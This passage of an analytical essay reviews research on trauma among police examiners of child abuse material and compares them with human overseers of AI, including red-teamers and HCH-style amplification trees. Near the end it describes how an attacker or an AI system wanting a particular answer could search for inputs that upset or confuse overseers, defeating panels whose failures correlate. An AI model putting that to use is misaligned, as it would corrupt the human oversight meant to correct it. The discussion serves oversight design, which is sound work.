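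The benefit is uncertain, though. Based on the percentages, only about 30 workers answered for the unblurred design and 38 for the hover design, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between 40 and 18 per cent runs from almost zero to about 43 points. The designs did not differ significantly in comfort or in the balance of positive and negative feelings. The workers had also tried the job on only nine images when they predicted how they would feel doing it.

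The accuracy result has a different weakness, because the team had removed ambiguous images beforehand. Hovering over a small area is enough to recognise an obvious picture, but someone judging whether an adolescent is 17 or 19 may need to see the whole image at once. Hovering also protects an examiner less than it protects a moderator. An examiner can dismiss a landscape without revealing anything, but to choose between Categories A and B she has to reveal the part of the image that shows the abuse.

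The two experiments may also conflict. Das and colleagues describe the blur in the Google test as non-interactive, but they also write in the same paper that Google's reviewers could see the original by hovering over it. If hovering did work, professionals disliked a feature quite similar to the one that crowd workers found least exhausting. A professional who has to uncover most of the images in a long queue may experience the blur as an extra step.

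Mitchell Lema and colleagues reported that investigators in the New Hampshire survey who often shrank images had slightly more post-traumatic symptoms (β = 0.12). Shrinking an image is unlikely to cause symptoms, and people who are already struggling have more reason to do it.

### Softened text

Chat logs and written stories can distress investigators as much as images do, and blurring them would make them unreadable. Park and colleagues tried changing the words instead. They asked 80 people, 11 of whom had experience as moderators, which of 100 Korean news comments to delete. Half of the comments were hateful. One group of 20 saw the original comments. A second group saw them with the target of the hatred hidden, and a third saw them with the offensive words replaced by milder paraphrases from a language model. The fourth group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original.

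The table gives each group's balance of good and bad feelings, on a scale from −24 to 24, before and after the task. Recall is the share of hateful comments that participants deleted.

| Group | Mood before | Mood after | Accuracy | Recall | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 12.0 | 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 18 |
| Target hidden | 10.7 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 18 |
| Words softened | 10.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 26 |
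| Both, with originals on request | 10.4 | −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 25 |

Mood fell sharply in every group, and afterwards the groups did not differ significantly in mood or fatigue. Yet 75 per cent of the people who read softened words agreed that the softening had protected their mental well-being. Agencies that ask staff whether they like a protective tool may therefore learn little about whether it protects them. The tool could still help in ways that a single short session cannot reveal. Several participants thought it kept them from absorbing the opinions in the comments.

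Accuracy did not differ significantly either, but with 20 people per group, the results for the last group are compatible with a true loss of up to about seven percentage points. The slight increase in recall reported in the abstract could easily be due to chance (p = .173). The clearest drawback was that both groups that read softened words took about 40 per cent longer.

The result that should worry police most is that all three groups with altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe (3.6 to 3.7 on a five-point scale) than the group that read the originals (3.9). A moderator who only has to keep or delete a comment can tolerate that shift, but a CSAM grader has to judge severity. Child protection workers with more trauma symptoms also tended to see less risk, so a measure meant to protect distressed graders could further lower severity ratings that distress may already be lowering.

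The experiment also made the software's task easier, because people had already marked the offensive words in the data set. A police force would need a person or another program to find those words first.

Video filters involve a similar trade-off. In *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions*, researchers tested six measures on people who, according to Park and colleagues, were annotating videos of car accidents. Turning the footage into a cartoon significantly reduced negative emotions, as did showing pleasant clips between the videos. Park and colleagues report that blurring and greyscale kept accuracy close to normal in that study, but they give no accuracy result for cartoons. A cartoon would remove much of the detail examiners use to judge age, though it might suit a supervisor who needs only a rough idea of a video's content.

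### Sound, breaks and time in the post

Participants in the New Hampshire survey who often turned the sound down or off tended to report better well-being, but apparently not fewer symptoms. One respondent in the policy study described a unit rule that keeps the evidence complete by having some staff watch a recording without sound while others only listen to it. An hour of video therefore takes two hours of staff time, and matching a voice to a face becomes harder. The unit also bars staff from viewing images in the last hour before they go home.

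Breaks are less likely to harm accuracy. Investigators who often took them had slightly fewer post-traumatic symptoms (β = −0.09). This was one of at least 12 significant results in about 40 comparisons between coping habits and symptoms. Chance alone would produce about two, so some of the links are probably real, but it is less clear what causes them. The strongest was between eating sugary snacks while viewing and more depression or anxiety (β = 0.21), and low mood is much more likely to cause the snacking than the reverse.

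Mihalache and Szostak recommend that software remind moderators to take a break after a certain amount or severity of material, because people absorbed in a demanding task are poor at noticing their own state. They cite research in which emotionally taxing work called for breaks of 20 minutes or more, and repetitive work called for short, frequent ones. Grading CSAM is both emotionally taxing and repetitive. Quotas also need to be lowered to allow for breaks. If an investigator takes ten minutes off every hour but her daily quota stays the same, she has a sixth less time for each image.

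What people do during breaks may matter less. In *Awe versus aww*, over 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts and saw pictures of baby animals or landscapes during their breaks. The pictures had little effect. People who had worked as moderators for longer had a worse experience of the task, which the researchers attribute to negative emotions building up over time. A single session cannot confirm that explanation, since the long-serving moderators may have differed from the others in many ways.

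Rotation and time limits are the least common measures in the table, and whether they would reduce harm depends on when the harm occurs. A unit with ten posts needs 40 people over 12 years if it has a three-year limit, but only ten if it has no limit and nobody leaves. If a fifth of newcomers develop lasting symptoms in their first months, rotation would raise the number affected from two to eight. If symptoms build up slowly with service, rotation would lower the number. The fairly stable scores in Craun and colleagues' three-year survey are some evidence against a slow build-up. Units that rotate staff also lose people who have learned to recognise victims and series of images.

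Few agencies check on staff who have left, so they seldom find out whether leaving the post helps. In *International health and wellness of online child sexual exploitation police personnel*, Simonovska, Sinclair and Duval (2023), researchers at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, surveyed 126 former and 516 current staff of online child sexual exploitation police units about how their health had changed since they joined or left. Answers from memory cannot replace a measurement taken before someone leaves, but they cover some of the people whom surveys of current staff miss.

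### Screening and counselling

Screening can keep vulnerable people out of the job only if a test can identify them. The New Hampshire team writes that screening police for vulnerability to mental illness has not been very successful, partly because candidates are reluctant to answer frankly. Even a moderately good test would turn away many suitable people. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants would develop serious symptoms, and a test flags 12 of them and 24 of the other 80. The agency would reject 36 people, two thirds of them wrongly. Eight of the 64 it accepted would develop symptoms, so the rate would fall from 20 to 12.5 per cent.

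Selection also happens informally. One respondent preferred investigators without daughters, because "they seem to last longer in the field". Nobody has tested whether they do, and the rule would exclude many capable people.

Mitchell Lema and colleagues planned to build a screening test for agencies, but concluded that the task forces did not need one and that stigma about seeking help was the more pressing problem. They produced a private self-check for burnout instead. It has nine yes-or-no items on mood, worry, post-traumatic symptoms and general health, and anyone with two or more yes answers is advised to seek support. In the survey, people who scored two had about 3.5 times the odds of high burnout of people who scored zero. The team calculated this from the same 500 people whose answers it used to build the tool, which usually makes a test look more accurate than it is. Individual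 items are weak indicators. For example, 43 per cent of people with high burnout could not control their worry, against 13 per cent of the others. But people with high burnout were a minority, so more than half of those with this symptom did not have high burnout. The items do not cover concentration, so the score does not show whether someone's grading has got worse.

Only 9 per cent of Seigfried-Spellar's participants had sought counselling. About a quarter of the agencies with a wellness programme make it compulsory, and some respondents wanted more agencies to do so, because colleagues cannot tell who is struggling if everyone has to attend. Others thought that investigators would resent compulsory sessions and that most staff did not need them. Compulsory sessions could also backfire if staff suspect, as some English examiners did, that the counsellor reports to managers. Respondents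 valued continuity, and one credited the success of their programme to having had the same doctor for five years.

A force that plans to introduce counselling could test it fairly cheaply by choosing units at random to start a year before the others. If the units also mixed test images into their normal queues, the trial would show whether counselling affected grading as well as symptoms.

### Whether to recruit for resilience

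Many agencies hope to hire people whom the work will not harm. In *The Skills And Resilience To Do One Of The Hardest Jobs*, Gullon-Scott (2026) criticizes a British police advertisement that asked for candidates with resilience. He argues that such wording makes coping the investigator's responsibility, so anyone who struggles seems to lack a quality they should have had when hired, and the employer escapes blame. He points instead to heavy caseloads, understaffing, tight deadlines, new technology introduced without a cut in casework, and supervisors who are out of touch with the job. Gullon-Scott leads on forensic mental health and well-being at a consultancy, so he may have a professional interest in employers taking more responsibility, but much of the survey evidence supports his emphasis on working conditions.

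Personal differences may still matter, however. Among the New Hampshire participants, the 70 people with high exposure and few symptoms scored highest on resilience, sense of purpose and orientation towards the future. Tehrani also found a link between neuroticism and secondary traumatic stress. An employer could reasonably conclude that some people are better suited to the job than others.

Researchers measured these qualities at the same time as the symptoms. The resilience questionnaire includes statements about being able to adapt to change, and someone who has slept badly for months is less likely to agree with them. The same 70 people also tended to have more control over their cases, ample time off, chances to debrief and news of how cases ended. They may have coped because they were resilient, or felt resilient because they worked in good units. To separate these explanations, researchers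 would need to measure resilience before people start the job and then follow them over time.

Few of the American agencies seem to recruit for resilience. Of the 113 respondents who described their other selection criteria, 80 mentioned experience and only nine mentioned mental health or resilience. Experience is at least relevant to work quality, but nobody has tested whether resilient people grade more accurately. Interviewers looking for toughness might well choose candidates who hide distress, and supervisors would then have less warning when one of them was struggling.

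Until someone can predict who will cope, improving working conditions is probably a better choice than screening. The evidence for improving conditions is also cross-sectional, but a lighter caseload or more control over assignments can help everyone in the unit, including people whom a screening test would have wrongly passed. Neither change requires examiners to see less of the images they are grading.

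## How far investigators resemble human overseers of AI

Police examiners look at abuse material because it is evidence. AI developers also need people to look at disturbing material, to find out what harmful output a system will produce and decide what it should refuse. Researchers know much less about these overseers than about investigators, so it is tempting to apply the police findings to overseers too.

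### Why overseers meet disturbing material

Some overseers are red-teamers, who try to get an AI system to produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the problem. Others label the text and images that developers use to train their systems. Content moderators do closely related work. In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who did at least one of these three jobs, and 25 of them did more than one. One red-teamer described having to generate sexual and violent content, including content about endangered children, and then test it and sort through it.

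Overseers may also have to judge questions that are too complicated for one person. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a way to train AI systems on such questions. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to an AI model and combines its answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly. The improved model helps the person with a harder question, and the cycle repeats. The researchers tested the method only on algorithmic problems, so the results do not show how people would cope with upsetting ones.

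*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the model learns by imitation. If M is the model, Amp(M) is a person who can consult M, and training makes M imitate Amp(M). Under perfect training, the process would settle at the point where the two are the same:

M = Amp(M)

Christiano calls this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The name contains itself because each person can consult others, who can consult others in turn, forming an enormous tree of people who each handle part of the question.

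Suppose an overseer has to decide whether a 300-page conversation between a user and an AI system contains a threat to a child. She gives 30 pages to each of ten helpers, and each helper gives three pages to each of ten more people. Those 100 people read the conversation, the ten helpers combine their reports, and the overseer combines the helpers' ten answers. Of the 111 people involved, 11 read none of the original conversation.

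If one of the 100 readers gets three pages so upsetting that she skims them and reports that they contain no threat, the helper above her sees only a report that looks like all the others. Trickery or threats in the text could also spoil an answer. Christiano mentions a thought experiment about torture that makes someone panic and answer irrationally.

Hiring 111 people for every question would be impractical, so an AI model would stand in for most of them. But an input that makes people answer badly would also make an accurate imitation of them answer badly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* acknowledges that the safety of HCH probably depends heavily on which people are in the tree and how they behave, and expresses the hope that developers can control what those people do. Developers can choose the people and write their instructions, but instructions cannot prevent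 someone from becoming upset.

Splitting the material gives readers some protection, since each sees only three pages. Christiano hoped that people who handled small pieces would also be harder to mislead, although he later concluded that this could not work by itself. However, an adult who is grooming a child may seem merely friendly in any three pages, and the pattern may be obvious only to someone who reads all 300. Police examiners face much the same tradeoff when software hides most of an image.

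### Content moderators

Content moderators are the best-studied people who do this kind of work outside the police. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and two thirds had moderated content about the physical or sexual abuse of children.

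Forty-three of them (26 per cent) scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD, and almost half scored above the cut-off for depression. The PTSD cut-off was 27.5 out of 80, which is 34 per cent of the way up the scale and close to where Bride's cut-off falls on the STSS. The PTSD rate is therefore roughly comparable with the 20 to 30 per cent of investigators who had high or severe levels of various symptoms in Lundmark and colleagues' review.

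In one passage, Gauthier and colleagues write that about half of the moderators probably had PTSD. They reach this figure, 47.8 per cent, by counting the same 43 people as a share of the 90 who reported a qualifying traumatic event. The questionnaire asked about events at any point in life, so some of the 43 may have been reacting to an assault or an accident rather than to their work.

Unlike most of the police research, the second part of the study included a comparison group and interviews by trained clinical assessors. The team compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who did technical support or labelled data that they did not expect to be distressing. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours.

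| Measure | 19 moderators | 26 support staff and labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the questionnaire cut-off for PTSD | 5 (26%) | 4 (15%) |
| Current PTSD, diagnosed by interview | 1 (5%) | 0 |
| Current mood disorder, diagnosed by interview | 3 (16%) | 0 |
| Major depression at some time in life | 11 (58%) | 7 (27%) |
| At least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches | 17 (89%) | 13 (50%) |
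| Hazardous drinking | 2 (11%) | 10 (38%) |

In the first two rows, five moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, but interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. With only 19 people, the true rate of PTSD could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 per cent. If questionnaires overestimate PTSD as much among investigators, far fewer of them have the disorder than the surveys suggest, although people without a diagnosis can still have symptoms that affect their work.

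Gauthier and colleagues also report that interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of support staff and labellers, which would be a very large effect. However, interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and the figures suggest that just one of the 26 support staff and labellers counted as having one. The other 25 apparently scored zero automatically. On the questionnaire, where many more of them reported a trauma, the two groups did not differ significantly.

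The mood disorder finding is also fragile. Three moderators and nobody in the comparison group had a current disorder. The team writes that moderators were eight times as likely to have one, but an ordinary ratio can't be calculated when one group has no cases. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the team's test, gives a p-value of about 0.07. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in mood disorders or depression. The difference in lifetime depression is larger, but some of those episodes may have come before the job.

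The number of hours participants spent each day on distressing material was not significantly related to PTSD symptoms or depression in either group. The link with exposure was similarly weak in the New Hampshire survey. Gauthier and colleagues point out that most moderators spent about four hours or less a day on such material, perhaps because employers limit it, so they could not measure the effect of longer days.

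The strongest predictor was how often people had negative thoughts about themselves, such as that they were failures. Depressed people have such thoughts almost by definition, so the correlation of .74 with depression is not surprising. Negative thoughts at the start of the Seattle study also predicted people's symptoms three months later, but the analysis apparently did not adjust for their initial symptoms. Craun and colleagues' finding about denial among American deputies has the same weakness.

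The team did not check whether moderators' decisions were right. The team suggests that slower reactions and lower efficiency might be signs of stress, and that employers could monitor them while keeping individual results private. Platforms could test this more easily than police forces can, because moderators make many decisions on a computer that could record how long each one took.

### Red-teamers and what laboratories have said about them

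Researchers have studied red-teamers much less. Only nine of the 67 people Zhang and colleagues surveyed did any red-teaming, as did seven of the 22 they interviewed. The typical red-teamer in the survey dealt with harmful content for 15 hours a week, an hour and a half at a time, while most respondents did so for 30 to 40 hours a week. All respondents had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it, compared with 48 respondents overall.

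Across the whole sample, people with more weekly exposure slept worse (r = .36, 95 per cent interval about .13 to .55). Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. The survey had no comparison group. Technology companies and their contractors helped recruit participants, and most of the research team worked at Microsoft.

Unlike police examiners, who look at images that offenders made, red-teamers help to create what upsets them, because they have to think like an offender and talk a system into cooperating. Zhang and colleagues found that workers could feel worse about themselves as they became better at this. One participant liked having a prepared list of prompts because somebody else had thought of them. A list may ease the guilt, but testers who only use a list will probably miss the failures that its writers did not foresee.

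In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) base their case for protecting red-teamers on this difference. They compare red-teamers to actors, some of whom take on the symptoms of the patients they play, and to soldiers. Soldiers who had killed had more PTSD symptoms than others with similar exposure to violence. Killing a person is far more extreme than typing a cruel prompt, and although the comparisons make harm to red-teamers plausible, they do not show how common it is.

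The direct evidence in Pendse and colleagues' paper comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' study and a newspaper article by two people who had done red-teaming. Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers suffer from intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and hypervigilance, but Zhang and colleagues reported those problems among content workers of all kinds. The two papers also share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, so they are not fully independent.

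Some laboratories have acknowledged the risk. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI recommends "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent" in its account of its work with outside testers. Anthropic surveyed its red-teamers about their well-being, and they said they felt positive about the tasks. Four red-teamers from Meta asked the audience at a hacker convention in 2024 to be kind to red-teamers. OpenAI's recommendation does not show that every tester gets this help, and Anthropic's result may reflect who volunteered or how long they worked.

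Pendse and colleagues want laboratories to go further, for example by giving testers separate accounts for red-teaming and ordinary messages, varying their projects, and employing support staff who know the job. They borrowed these ideas from other professions and did not test them on red-teamers.

One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said that frequent exposure had hardened them to harmful content, and that this "can cloud" their judgment. This remark comes closest to addressing work quality, but it is a single comment, and nobody compared the person's decisions before and after they became hardened. Police investigators have expressed similar worries.

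### Comparing the two kinds of work

The overseer most like a police investigator would be a member of a small expert team who volunteers to judge the worst material an AI system receives or produces. The last column of the table is a judgment about how far research on investigators applies to that overseer.

| Feature | Investigators of CSAM | Overseers of AI systems | How well the research applies |
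|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and training | Some teams consist of volunteers, and many agencies let staff opt out | An expert team could recruit and train volunteers | Well |
| Type of judgment | Written legal categories, with hard borderline cases | Written rules about content, with hard borderline cases | Well |
| Cost of a mistake | A child in danger, or a wrong conviction | A flaw that training may copy into a widely used system | Well |
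| Material | Mostly images and video | Mostly text, often with images | Partly |
| Length of exposure | Often years | From one short task to years | Well for long jobs, poorly for short ones |
| Purpose of the material | Not made to harm the examiner | Someone may design it to harm or mislead the overseer | Poorly |
| Colleagues | Usually a unit, often a second reviewer | Often remote work under confidentiality agreements | Partly |

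Moderators have more in common with today's overseers than investigators do in material and working conditions, but they are less like the expert volunteer. Nearly four fifths of the 166 moderators earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less. Zhang and colleagues also met content workers who had expected an easy job and wished somebody had warned them. Neither group is therefore a complete model for overseers, and research on investigators is most useful for questions about expertise and borderline judgments.

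Eight of the nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey worked with text, and six with images. Investigators read disturbing text too, and some find it as distressing as images. *Walk A Mile In Their Shoes* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses how messages, descriptions and AI prompts affect forensic investigators psychologically, so some police examiners are now reading the same kind of text that red-teamers read.

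An experiment that Pendse and colleagues describe suggests that text is usually milder, though not harmless. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner whenever she made a mistake in a memory task, and they knew that she was not real. Those who could see and hear her showed clear physical signs of stress. Those who communicated with her only by text were also more stressed than at rest, but less than those who could see and hear her.

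Readers may differ widely around this average, because they have to picture the material themselves. Among the 90 international moderators with a qualifying trauma, those who used mental imagery more often in everyday life had somewhat more PTSD symptoms (β = 0.22). The link was weaker and not significant among the American participants, and the moderators saw images as well as text, so this is only weak evidence that people with vivid imaginations would find reading harder.

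Readers are also harder to protect. Zhang and colleagues' participants rated speed controls for video and audio as the most useful tools, but these have no equivalent for a written page. Software that softens the worst words, as in Park and colleagues' experiment, also makes comments seem less severe.

Most surveys of investigators measure symptoms that have lasted at least a week in people who have done the job for years. An overseer who reads three pages and answers an hour later has no time to develop secondary traumatic stress first. The danger is a sudden reaction, and experiments on momentary stress in paramedics and call handlers are a better guide to it than any survey in this field. The distinction matters because lasting symptoms and momentary anxiety had opposite associations with child protection workers' judgments.

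In the purest version of HCH, every helper is a copy of the same person, and each copy starts fresh. A copy of Marta, the invented examiner, would react to the thousandth upsetting question as she did to the first, without building up symptoms or getting used to the material. The early weeks of police work would therefore be more relevant, since investigators remember reacting most strongly then, but nobody has measured grading errors among new recruits.

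Overseers who red-team or label data as a career, however, may do the work for years, and the police findings on workload, respect and support probably apply to them quite well.

A person or AI system that wanted a particular answer from an overseer could search for whatever upset or confused that overseer most, whereas the people who make CSAM are not trying to impair an examiner's judgment. Some text is meant to change its reader's mind, and Pendse and colleagues cite reports of moderators who came to share the fringe beliefs in the posts they reviewed. Rates of distress among investigators reflect material that nobody chose for its effect on them, so they could greatly underestimate the effect of material selected to upset or confuse an overseer.

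Examiners usually have colleagues who know what the work is like, but many red-teamers work remotely, and confidentiality agreements stop many from discussing what they find. Only about half of the international moderators worked in a team. Those who had talked about their job with fewer people had more symptoms of PTSD and depression, although feeling unwell may also lead people to talk less.

In a tree like HCH, some isolation is deliberate, because readers who confer may adopt each other's mistakes, as reviewers who see earlier votes might. Overseers could still support each other if they submitted their answers independently and met afterwards. Pendse and colleagues suggest that confidentiality agreements may cover the vulnerabilities that testers discover but not their feelings, which would let testers from different companies support each other.

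### How individual failures add up

No researcher has measured how often an upsetting input causes an overseer to answer wrongly, so all the rates below are invented. They illustrate how much the results depend on whether overseers fail independently or together.

Take the 100 readers at the bottom of the tree. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

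1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each reader in the tree is right 99 per cent of the time, at least one will therefore fail in 63 per cent of cases. To bring that down to 1 per cent, each reader could fail only about once in 10,000 times. A failure need not ruin the final answer, since the pages that reader handled may not have mattered or someone higher up may notice the mistake. In the example, though, a single missed threat is enough to make the overseer wrong.

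Developers could give each part to three people and take the majority answer. Even if each person fails 10 per cent of the time, two or more of them fail together in only 2.8 per cent of cases:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If each reader fails 1 per cent of the time, assigning three readers to each part and taking the majority judgement would reduce the chance of at least one failure among the 100 parts from 63 per cent to about 3 per cent. This would take 300 readers instead of 100, and three times as many people would see each disturbing page.

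The calculation assumes that the three people fail independently. If the same one input in ten upsets all three, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, just as a single reader would be. A panel can also do worse than one person. Suppose that 15 per cent of inputs are so disturbing that 60 per cent of people fail on them, and that nobody fails on the rest. A single reader then fails 9 per cent of the time, and a majority of three fails 9.7 per cent of the time, because most people fail on the disturbing inputs.

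Copies of one person are the extreme case. A page that upsets Marta will probably upset every copy of her, so asking three copies is little better than asking one. An attacker could exploit this by testing inputs on a model that imitates Marta. If one input in 10,000 upset her, an overseer who received random inputs would seldom see one, but an attacker who tried 10,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

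Research on investigators helps distinguish reactions that people share, such as distress at live abuse videos, from those that depend on a person's own life, such as parents' distress at cases about children.

A developer could therefore make a panel more independent by choosing people whose lives differ, so that a case about a toddler does not go to three parents of toddlers. To check whether this works, the developer could give every member the same difficult test items separately and count how often they all fail on the same one. If three members each fail on 10 per cent of items and their errors are independent, all three should fail on about 1 item in 1,000. If they all fail on 1 in 20, the developer needs a different safeguard for those items, because adding readers would cause more distress and hardly improve accuracy.
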